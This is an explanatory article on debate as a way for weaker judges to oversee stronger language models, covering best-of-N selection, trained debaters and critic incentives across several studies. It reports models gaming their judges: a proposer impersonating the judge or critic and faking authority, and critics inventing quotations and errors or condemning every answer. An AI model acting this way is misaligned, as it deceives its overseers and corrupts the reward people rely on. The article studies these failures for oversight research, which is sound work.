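where a small β means that the agent nearly always takes the better-paid option. With β set to 1, a D of 1.4 gives 80 per cent truthful arguments and a D of 0.33 gives 58 per cent. As β approaches zero, the formula predicts honesty under every set of rules in the table, since D is positive in all of them.

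But these are averages over questions. A self-interested agent could tell the truth when that benefits it and lie on the questions where the judge prefers the falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that later work also look at the worst cases. Even then, p_F depends on how well the model lies when told to, so a low value may only mean that the model is bad at lying.

### Keeping the best of many arguments

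Best-of-N sampling makes a prompted debater more persuasive without changing the model. The model writes several arguments, a scorer rates them, and the highest-rated one goes into the debate.

Suppose the model has written a pool of N arguments, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest. The researcher draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best. The chance of keeping the argument with rank r is

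(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With a pool of 50 arguments, the chance of drawing the top one in ten draws is 1 − (49/50)^10, or about 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw.

The formula shows how selection can help at first and then do harm. Suppose 20 of the 50 items are right answers and the judge ranks them above almost all the wrong ones, but one wrong answer fools the judge and takes first place.

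| Draws | Chance of keeping the answer that fools the judge | Chance of keeping a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 84% |
| 10 | 18% | 81% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |

The average score the judge gives rises with each row of the table, so a developer who saw only the scores would not notice that the answers had started to get worse.

### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

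Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test whether debate would still work with stronger debaters. Their scorer, GPT-4-Turbo, had no access to the story under debate, so selecting the arguments it scored highest resembled optimising against the judge. They built 20 debaters from four language models by varying the number of samples and, in some cases, having a model criticise and rewrite its arguments.

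They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64 per cent of the time. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Judges were also more accurate when both debaters were stronger. Khan's debate accuracies of 76 per cent with AI judges and 88 per cent with human judges came from the most persuasive of these debaters.

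In consultancy, by contrast, selection made judges less accurate, because it improved the consultants who argued for wrong answers more than those who argued for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to improve the deceptive arguments. A dishonest debater has the same room to improve, but its opponent can quote the passage it leaves out. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was still a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

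These results came from models released in 2023 and one task, in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including some in which the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

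Debate beat random consultancy on every kind of task. When only the debaters had the article, debate also beat having the judge answer without it, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On mathematics, logic and other questions with no hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little compared with answering alone, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

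In that study, the debater model itself picked the most persuasive of four arguments. This raised its Elo rating but didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. Overall, judges were still somewhat more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the trend was weaker than in Khan's experiment and hardly visible where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues call the judge's failure to improve with selection a mildly negative sign for training, because best-of-N is meant to approximate training.

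Their results are more encouraging when debaters choose their own answer. The model chose correctly on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the kind of task. Judges noticed its wrong answers far more often in debate than in open consultancy, but the opponent's objections also led them to reject its right answers somewhat more often. A developer who mainly fears rewarding a model's existing mistakes might accept that trade-off.

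### Scoring each answer against its critics

Khan's method chooses a debater's argument before the opponent has replied to it. A proposer who expects criticism should instead prefer the answer that will hold up best after the critic has replied. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used a nested form of best-of-N that takes the critic's reply into account.

An invented example has one right answer, one wrong answer and two critiques of each. The entries are the judge's probabilities that the answer is right.

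| | No critique | Weak critique | Strong critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

1. **No critic.** A proposer that draws two answers with replacement and keeps the higher-scoring one ends up with the wrong answer three times out of four. Compared with choosing at random, its average score rises from 0.70 to 0.75, while its accuracy falls from 50 to 25 per cent.
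2. **A critic that picks at random.** The right answer now averages 0.55 and the wrong one 0.40. The proposer keeps the right answer three times out of four.
3. **A critic that selects.** The critic also draws twice and keeps the critique that lowers the score more, so it uses the strong critique three times out of four. The right answer is now worth 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.525, and the wrong one 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.25. The proposer is still right 75 per cent of the time.

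The better critic lowered the wrong answer's score, but the right answer was already ahead. Selecting critiques improves accuracy only if it changes which answer scores higher. Suppose instead that the wrong answer scores 0.90 after the weak critique and 0.30 after the strong one. It beats the right answer when a random critic gives it an average of 0.60, but loses when a selective critic lowers that average to 0.45. The proposer's accuracy therefore rises from 25 to 75 per cent.

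If the debate includes a rebuttal, the proposer also writes several replies to each critique and favours those that raise the judge's score. Working backward from the end of the debate then gives each answer a value that accounts for the selected critiques and replies.

### What a critic and a rebuttal add

Arcadia Alignment generated 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. For each question, this took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500, while judging cost about $3. The judge gave a one-word verdict, and the researchers took its score from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". They can then calculate the effect of more or less selection on either side without generating new samples.

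The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The researchers repeated the work with two other debaters and two other judges. They used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). Sonnet got each question right in more than 5 but at most 60 per cent of its attempts, which left room for improvement. The researchers were interested in whether the selected answer was correct, because that is what a developer would keep after training.

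Selecting against the judge alone had opposite effects on different tasks. On the grid puzzles, keeping the best of 20 answers raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often as selection increased, but its answers became less accurate. This is judge hacking without any training, by a model whose only task was to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues expect training on debates to lead to judge hacking too, unless developers restrict the players.

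| Change to the rules | Programming | Grid puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a critic | More accurate, less judge hacking | More accurate | More accurate, less judge hacking |
| Then add a rebuttal | More accurate | More accurate | Less accurate, though the proposer wins more |
| Select the best critiques or rebuttals | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The gains in programming and grid puzzles didn't come from more text alone. When the researchers gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used, it improved less than it did with a critic and a rebuttal. In Lean, the extra thinking helped more than the debate did. Arcadia Alignment suggests that these proofs mainly need one long, unbroken line of reasoning. A defence of a faulty proof may also sound convincing to a judge that cannot run Lean, which would explain why rebuttals raised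 the win rate and lowered accuracy.

Selecting critiques showed no gain, which fits poorly with the theory, since the theory relies heavily on the critic's effort to win. The ordinary critic may already have been good enough to put the answers in the right order, as in step 2 of the small example. The test may also have been unable to detect a small gain, because strong selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques, so the estimates become noisier just as the effect should become larger.

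A follow-up comment on the study found that most of the method's benefit comes from averaging. For the "unselected" critic, the researchers average the judge's score over the critiques in the pool, which cancels out many of the judge's random errors. The follow-up also found that choosing the harshest critique adds little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A debate that gives the judge only one critique would miss much of the benefit.

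Selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critics found inputs that broke a faulty program. One wrong program concerned a random walk that paints every point it visits. The simplest case that reveals the error has three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. The weak critique put the average number of steps needed to paint both ends at six, which matched the program's output, and the judge still gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. The strong critique put the average at four and included the claim that the program was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

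The correct answer is five. The first step reaches one end, and reaching the other end takes four more on average, because every two steps have an even chance of getting there. The program was wrong, but so was the critique that convinced the judge. Selection rewards a critic for convincing the judge, and a false counterexample to a correct program could convince the judge just as well.

On another problem, no critic could find a working counterexample, and selecting critiques made the result worse. The set-up may partly explain this. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which left the judge little reason to trust them. The prompt also forbade critics from conceding, even when the answer was right.

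The experiment used few questions, and the researchers did not test other debater prompts. A second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always, gave similar results. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a trained model would learn on one question and use on all the others.

### When the critic is a better judge than the judge

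Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. They did not use best-of-N, and they looked at whether the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their June 2026 update covers eight combinations of task and models. In each, a stronger model plays both debaters and a weaker model from the same family judges.

They report macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers. The F1 score for each group is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it puts an answer in that group) and recall (the share of the group's answers it finds). If a proposer is right 60.8 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 60.8 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

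| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Debate | Debate without rebuttals | Consultancy | Answer only | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 points |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 |
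| Code, Qwen 35B / 4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 |
| Maths, Qwen 35B / 4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

On logic and code, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no real difference in the other two. On maths, it helped with the two stronger pairings but not with the weakest. However, with the gpt-oss models, a judge who saw only the proposer's answer to a maths problem did as well as one who read the whole debate. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy there came from avoiding the harm a consultant does by continuing to talk.

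Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's claims. The weaker judges tended to summarise the arguments instead, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

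Even the judges that benefited may have done little checking. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this gap is expected, since critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge probably accepts the critic's opinion mostly without checking it. This works well when the critic reports its honest view, but a critic rewarded for winning could exploit the same trust.

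Julian Michael, who led the New York University experiment with human debaters, raised two objections in the comments. One was that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split between "right" and "wrong", which could make debate look better than consultancy even if both judges were guessing. Elasky's team replied that this effect would account for only about one point of the 14-point gap in the larger Qwen pairing on code. They also published the differences in plain accuracy in that reply, and these are smaller but favour debate in the same five pairings.

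Michael also said the method sounded more like a grader with extra help than an adversarial debate, and the team agreed that it isn't adversarial. Their results are therefore better evidence about the value of a well-informed second opinion than about what self-interested critics would do.

The same difference may explain why rebuttals had little effect here but helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's tasks. A critic that must always attack will also attack right answers, so the proposer needs a chance to reply. There is less to rebut when the critic can agree, because it makes fewer false accusations.

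### When a little fact-checking makes judges worse

Letting judges check some of the claims, an obvious remedy if they trust debaters too much, backfired in one small experiment. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated about invented countries described in a text that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular claim. Each percentage below comes from 318 debates.

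| Claims the judge could check | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this was tested in only 39 debates. With fewer checks, it often asked the checker about a claim from the honest side that was true in substance but worded more strongly than the text. The checker answered "no", and the judge ruled against the honest debater. A better checker could probably make this mistake less common.

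The smaller judge more often picked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side to check. The checker confirmed it, and the judge then trusted the rest of that side's case. A better checker would not help, because the checker's answer was correct. The debaters in this experiment were not trained or selected to exploit the checks, but a debater optimised against such a judge could learn to fill a false argument with accurate details.

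## What happens when language models are trained to win

Training changes the model, so over many small steps it can lead to arguments that the model would almost never have written at the start. Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arguments that the model already writes.

### Early training on stories

In 2023 Radhakrishnan trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers to the QuALITY reading questions. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, he reports that the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. But he was also training the judge on the right answers, and its accuracy was not strongly linked to the debaters' skill, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

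Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned a version of GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts to act as the judge, then kept it fixed while they trained the debaters. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and it too argued for an assigned answer to a question about a story the judge couldn't see. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate to its end from each one. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce the speech that had left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

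After training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The judge also sided more often with consultants trained in the same way, 50 per cent of the time instead of 36, but its accuracy did not improve.

During training, debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted from the story, while consultants quoted less. By the end, 98 per cent of the quoted material in the consultants' second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters' gains also carried over to a second judge, GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between win rates under the two judges. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had probably learned some quirks of the judge used in training.

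Replying to the opponent contributed little, as the judge's accuracy under four arrangements shows.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Reading speeches from two consultants, who never saw each other's arguments, provided seven of those points. Debates with one turn, which leave no room for replies, were as accurate as debates with two. The judge therefore benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both sides. Because the researchers assigned the answers the models defended, the experiment could not show whether the reward would lead a model to choose the right one.

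### A proposer that chooses its own answer

The Google DeepMind experiment on competition mathematics tests that choice directly. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Alice's reward is r, the share of the judge's votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to solve problems for the judge without a critic, and also trained it with rewards based on the true answers.

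| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Training on true answers shows roughly how much the model could have gained from a perfect judge. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovers

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap. This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the upper figure comes from a single run. At the lower end of that run's 95 per cent interval, 75.85, debate would have recovered about 66 per cent. The gain itself is only two points, and the researchers note that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent.

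After accuracy peaked, it fell with further training when there was no critic, but levelled off with debate. A developer can find the peak only by checking answers, and the tasks debate is meant for have no answer key. For those tasks, accuracy late in training matters more than peak accuracy.

The judge's verdicts explain the difference. The researchers measured them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The MCC is

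(70 × 20 − 5 × 5) / √(75 × 75 × 25 × 25) ≈ 0.73.

The numerator is the product of the counts of the two kinds of correct verdict, minus the product of the counts of the two kinds of mistake. The denominator is the square root of the product of the numbers of accepted, rejected, right and wrong answers. If Alice then learns a persuasive style and the judge accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.34, but her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94. In the runs without a critic, the reward also rose while the MCC and accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

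Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or from Bob, and she did this in about 90 per cent of her answers by the time training was 30 per cent complete. She also skipped steps, used an authoritative tone and claimed that problems were flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she didn't impersonate anyone.

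Tricks of this kind transfer easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was much smaller for a model rewarded by the judge, probably because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. The hacking continued even when the judge was shown two solutions to compare, or when Alice had to number her steps.

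### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the model quickly hacked this judge. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from Alice raised the model's accuracy to nearly the level it had reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, rebuttals made no difference, perhaps because its verdicts were already reliable.

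The debates that improved Alice's first answers were unattractive. Bob invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capitals. Alice replied in the same style and accused him of dishonesty. The developers plan to keep only her first answers.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction. In each setup, with and without a critic, her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, and debate again did better than the judge alone. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to always argue for the wrong verdict. He kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy still rose to a similar peak.

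Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Following an instruction to answer wrongly lowers Alice's reward on almost every problem, so training strongly discourages this behaviour. An aim that barely lowers her reward, such as getting the judge to blame the maintenance crew in the bridge example, would be much harder to train away.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and found more accurate proposals and worse judge hacking. Wells and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-30B for both debaters and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The critic spoke once in the short version of the debate, and spoke again after the proposer's rebuttal in the long version.

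With the weaker judge, proposals became more accurate in both versions. Their final accuracy was between that of a trained consultant and that of a model trained on true answers. But in the long version, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more right answers. The critic had learned to attack every solution in emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and condemned the solution in its last, when nobody could reply. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the same habits appeared more slowly and did less damage.

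These results come from one random seed, and the researchers had spent more time adjusting the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The comparison between the two is therefore tentative, but the critic's behaviour is clear from the transcripts.

Proposals improved even as the judge rejected more right answers. This is possible because only the differences in reward between attempts matter in training. The proposer tries each problem eight times, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward for those attempts from each attempt's reward. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.6 more on average. If harsh criticism lowers these rates to 40 and 10 per cent, a right answer still earns 0.3 more, so training still favours it. The proposer loses its incentive to answer correctly only if the judge rejects right and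 wrong answers equally often.

### Why the critic does not concede

The critic's behaviour follows from his reward. Bob receives 1 − r, so he gains when the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if she is right, and he gives up his chance of a rejection if he agrees with her. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often the judge rejects Alice's answer, which is also Bob's average reward.

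| Bob's critique | Alice's answer is right | Alice's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the answer is right | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Points out a real error | Impossible | 0.80 |
| Makes up an error | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Bob does best by pointing out real errors when he can find them and making up errors when he can't. Alice then wins 75 per cent of the time with a right answer and 20 per cent with a wrong one. If Bob had admitted that her right answers were right, she would have won with 95 per cent of them. His bluffing makes a right answer less valuable to her, but she is still 55 percentage points more likely to win with one than with a wrong answer.

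Suppose Bob discovers a style of attack that makes the judge reject 85 per cent of all answers, right or wrong. It beats everything else in the table, so he uses it every time. Alice then wins 15 per cent of her debates whatever she answers, so she no longer has an incentive to be right. The danger comes less from false objections than from objections that work equally well against right and wrong answers.

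A long critique was an objection of this kind. When Kenton and colleagues left critiques unlimited in early experiments, Bob's grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. Alice's accuracy collapsed during training, according to the blog post that accompanied the paper. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words for critiques and rebuttals and reduced the reward of any player who went over. Bob's private reasoning remained unlimited, so he could still look for errors for as long as he liked.

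The limits stopped the collapse, but the conflict of interest remained. One version of Bob's prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm right solutions. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that she was right. Bob behaved the same way under both prompts. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also complained about the wording of problems, for instance that a question didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints sometimes won him a vote or two but seldom a majority.

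Bob probably raised false objections partly because the debate reward gives him no reason to admit that a solution is right. He can learn to recognize many right solutions. When the researchers separately trained him with the true answers to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well.

Speaking order adds to the critic's advantage. Alice has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while Bob reads it before responding and needs only one objection that works. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it forces Alice to write a very convincing solution. If Bob also speaks last, as in the long version used by Wells and colleagues, Alice can't answer his final objection, so it only has to convince the judge. An invented error then helps him as much as a real one that the judge finds equally convincing, even if Alice could have refuted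 it in one sentence.

### Remedies and what they cost

Competitive debaters have dealt with similar problems for decades. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 essay by a former high-school debater, notes that American policy debate bans new arguments in the closing speeches and lets the side defending the proposal speak last. Commenters with experience of both competitive and AI debate doubted that human formats would help much, because human debaters also exploit their judges. In policy debate, for example, speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. The table lists these rules and others that commenters and researchers have proposed.

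| Change to the rules | Tactic it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the length of critiques | Overwhelming the judge with text | Bob may lack room to explain a subtle error |
| Give the proposer the last turn | Objections that nobody can answer | Alice also gets the last word when she is wrong |
| Ban new arguments in the last turn | Saving the main objection for the end | The judge must notice what is new, and both sides must present their whole case early |
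| Have both sides write their last turns at the same time | Adapting to the opponent's last turn | Both sides can still save arguments for the end |
| Let a debater give up some reward for another turn | Leaving a false objection unanswered | Debates become longer and more expensive |
| Penalise critiques that the proposer shows to be unfounded | Made-up errors | Someone has to decide which critiques are unfounded |

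Requiring debaters to present their whole case early seriously limits what debate can settle, because debates over arguments written out in full can settle only the problems in MA, far short of the 2018 result for PSPACE.

Rewarding the critic for conceding would address the conflict directly. If Bob, in the earlier table, could end the debate by conceding and receive 0.3, he would do better to concede when the answer is right, because making up an error earns him only 0.25. When the answer is wrong, pointing out a real error would still earn him 0.80. But some wrong answers may be so convincing that no objection, real or invented, would make the judge reject them more than 28 per cent of the time, and Bob would concede those too.

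If the developer adds the 0.3 to the usual rewards, the players receive 1.3 in total from a conceded debate instead of 1, which gives them a reason to agree that Bob will always concede. If the 0.3 comes out of Alice's reward, the total stays at 1, but she receives only 0.7 for a right answer that nobody disputes. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, debates that could end in a draw did no better than training without a critic.

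Another option is to pay the critic for being right. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics that read several models' answers to a question and then give their own. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and leaving aside a term for length, the training signal for a critic is

2 × (its own score) − 2 × (the share of the other models that were right).

If a quarter of the other models were right, a critic that answers correctly gets +1.5 and one that answers incorrectly gets −0.5. If all of them were right, a critic that agrees gets 0 and one that invents an error and gives a different answer gets −2. This scoring removes the incentive to attack right answers, but it requires an answer key, and a developer who has one can train the proposer on it directly.

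Kenton and colleagues used known correct answers to train Bob, the critic, rewarding him whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking Alice's answer or supporting it. Even so, he became more persuasive only slowly, possibly because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

Developers could also check the critic's claims with something other than the judge. In *RLAC* by Wu and colleagues (2026), a critic learns to find likely errors in a text or program while the writer learns to avoid them. An outside check verifies the errors the critic reports, so the critic gets no reward for making one up. This works for facts and for code that a computer can test, but not for objections that only a person's judgement could settle.

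A simpler idea is to leave the critic untrained, since a fixed critic can't learn to bluff. The evidence is mixed. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, a critic that just followed its prompt provided nearly all the benefit. In the DeepMind team's preliminary training runs, fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and Wu and colleagues also found trained critics more effective. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference, because a long training run gives a proposer many more chances to find what a fixed critic overlooks than choosing the best of 20 answers does.

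Elasky and colleagues avoid the conflict differently, by letting the critic agree with the proposer and not rewarding it for winning. This suits a critic that already reports what it believes, but it removes the competitive pressure to search for errors, which debate was meant to provide.

### Training with the prover-estimator rules

The estimator in prover-estimator debate never has to claim that an answer contains an error, so this format might avoid the critic's conflict of interest. Guan and Hou tried to train language models to debate this way, using reading questions from QuALITY. Larger commercial models judged the claim at the end of each debate.

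They report that the players settled into strategies that conveyed little information. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and its rolling accuracy stayed near 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a trained model, the smaller claims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator set every probability near one half even though it could read the story.

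Guan and Hou did most of their work with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters. They also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw no clear improvement. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training, and its prover learned only once every five rounds, for a total of about 24 updates. A penalty also kept the prover close to the original model, and measurements showed that the 1B model had hardly changed. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well.

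An opponent who always says one half should be easy to beat. Under the theorem's rules, a prover who knows that a claim is true can say that one half is too low and gain half a point when the judge confirms the claim. A prover who misses such gains is not playing its best reply, so the players in the experiment hardly learned, and we can't infer from their behavior what skilled players would do at equilibrium.

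The training set-up also differed from the game in the theorem, where the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on labelled claims to minimise its Brier score, so its reward did not depend on how much the prover won. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimator's probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Always answering one half gives a score of 0.25, which is hard for a weak reader to improve on.

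Guan and Hou say that their result doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer the smaller claims and that its arguments are stable, but these provers could not reliably produce claims related to the question. The debates were also too shallow to contain an obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou still call the failure structural, because poor splits make the judge's labels noisy, noisy labels make the estimator worse, and a poor estimator gives the prover little to learn from. Models that can already split a question sensibly might escape this cycle, and an experiment with them would be a much better test of the protocol.

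Under their plan for further work, a developer would first check that the final verdicts are reliable, then collect sensible splits, train the estimator on them, and only then let the two players learn against each other.

### Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium

Even capable players may not reach an equilibrium if each keeps adapting to the other. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied how players could learn a game whose moves are whole passages of text. They measure learning by regret, which for a series of T games is

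(the total reward from the best single move, chosen with hindsight) − (the total reward actually received).

In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Standard methods for keeping regret low need to consider every possible move. If a speech is 1,000 bits long, there are N = 2^1000 possible speeches, far too many to list. A language model could replace the list by proposing the best reply to the opponent's past moves.

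But a player who always gives the exact best reply to past play is predictable. If two players each show heads or tails, and one wins when the coins match, an opponent who knows the player's rule can predict each choice and win every round. In general, an efficient player who relies on exact best replies may have regret on the order of √N, where N is the number of possible speeches. For 1,000-bit speeches, that is about 2^500. If the player adds random noise to the past rewards before choosing the best reply, regret over T games falls to the order of √(T × ln N). Over a million games, this is about 0.026 per game, ignoring constant factors.

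Chen and colleagues tried the idea with GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions. They added noise to the judge's feedback, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. All three changes raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination reached statistical significance, at p = 0.045 on a one-sided test. That result would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three versions. The experiment did not change any model's weights, so it tested how debaters use feedback within a debate, not how they learn across thousands of debates.

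The guarantee also applies to play averaged over the whole series, but a developer normally deploys the last version of the model. In the coin game, two players can keep switching between heads and tails even as their averages approach one half. In debate, the 2018 paper's cycle of honesty and lying could likewise continue without being visible in the average.

Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by having each version of Alice play slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. These matches reveal changes that self-play hides, because the win rate in self-play stays the same when both players improve at the same rate. Alice improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training and Bob until about 25 per cent. After that, neither showed steady progress or clear cycles. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time. An equilibrium would produce this pattern, but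 both players could also have become stuck, for instance because they shared one set of weights that had to learn two conflicting roles.

### Why the studies reached different verdicts

| | Debaters | Judge | Who chooses the answer | Limit on each critique | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, without the story | The researchers | No critic; both sides make speeches | More accurate verdicts |
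| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The proposer | 50 to 150 words | More accurate answers, stable verdicts |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | The proposer | 768 tokens, roughly 550 words | More accurate answers, worse verdicts |
| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1B to 8B | Larger commercial models | The researchers' set-up | No critic; the estimator gives probabilities | Little learning |

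Proposals became more accurate in both mathematics experiments, but the results for the judge differed. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had different amounts of room to improve. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems at the start. The other team had restricted its model's reasoning to make the task harder, and the Gemini model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. When most solutions are right, the critic has few real errors to find and more to gain from learning to bluff.

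The length of the critiques probably matters at least as much. Without word limits, the Gemini critic also dominated the game, although in that run the proposer's accuracy collapsed too. The Qwen run lasted only about 100 steps, so a longer one might have ended the same way. The strength of the judge also matters, since Gemini's Bob made up quotations after the researchers weakened the judge, even with a word limit.

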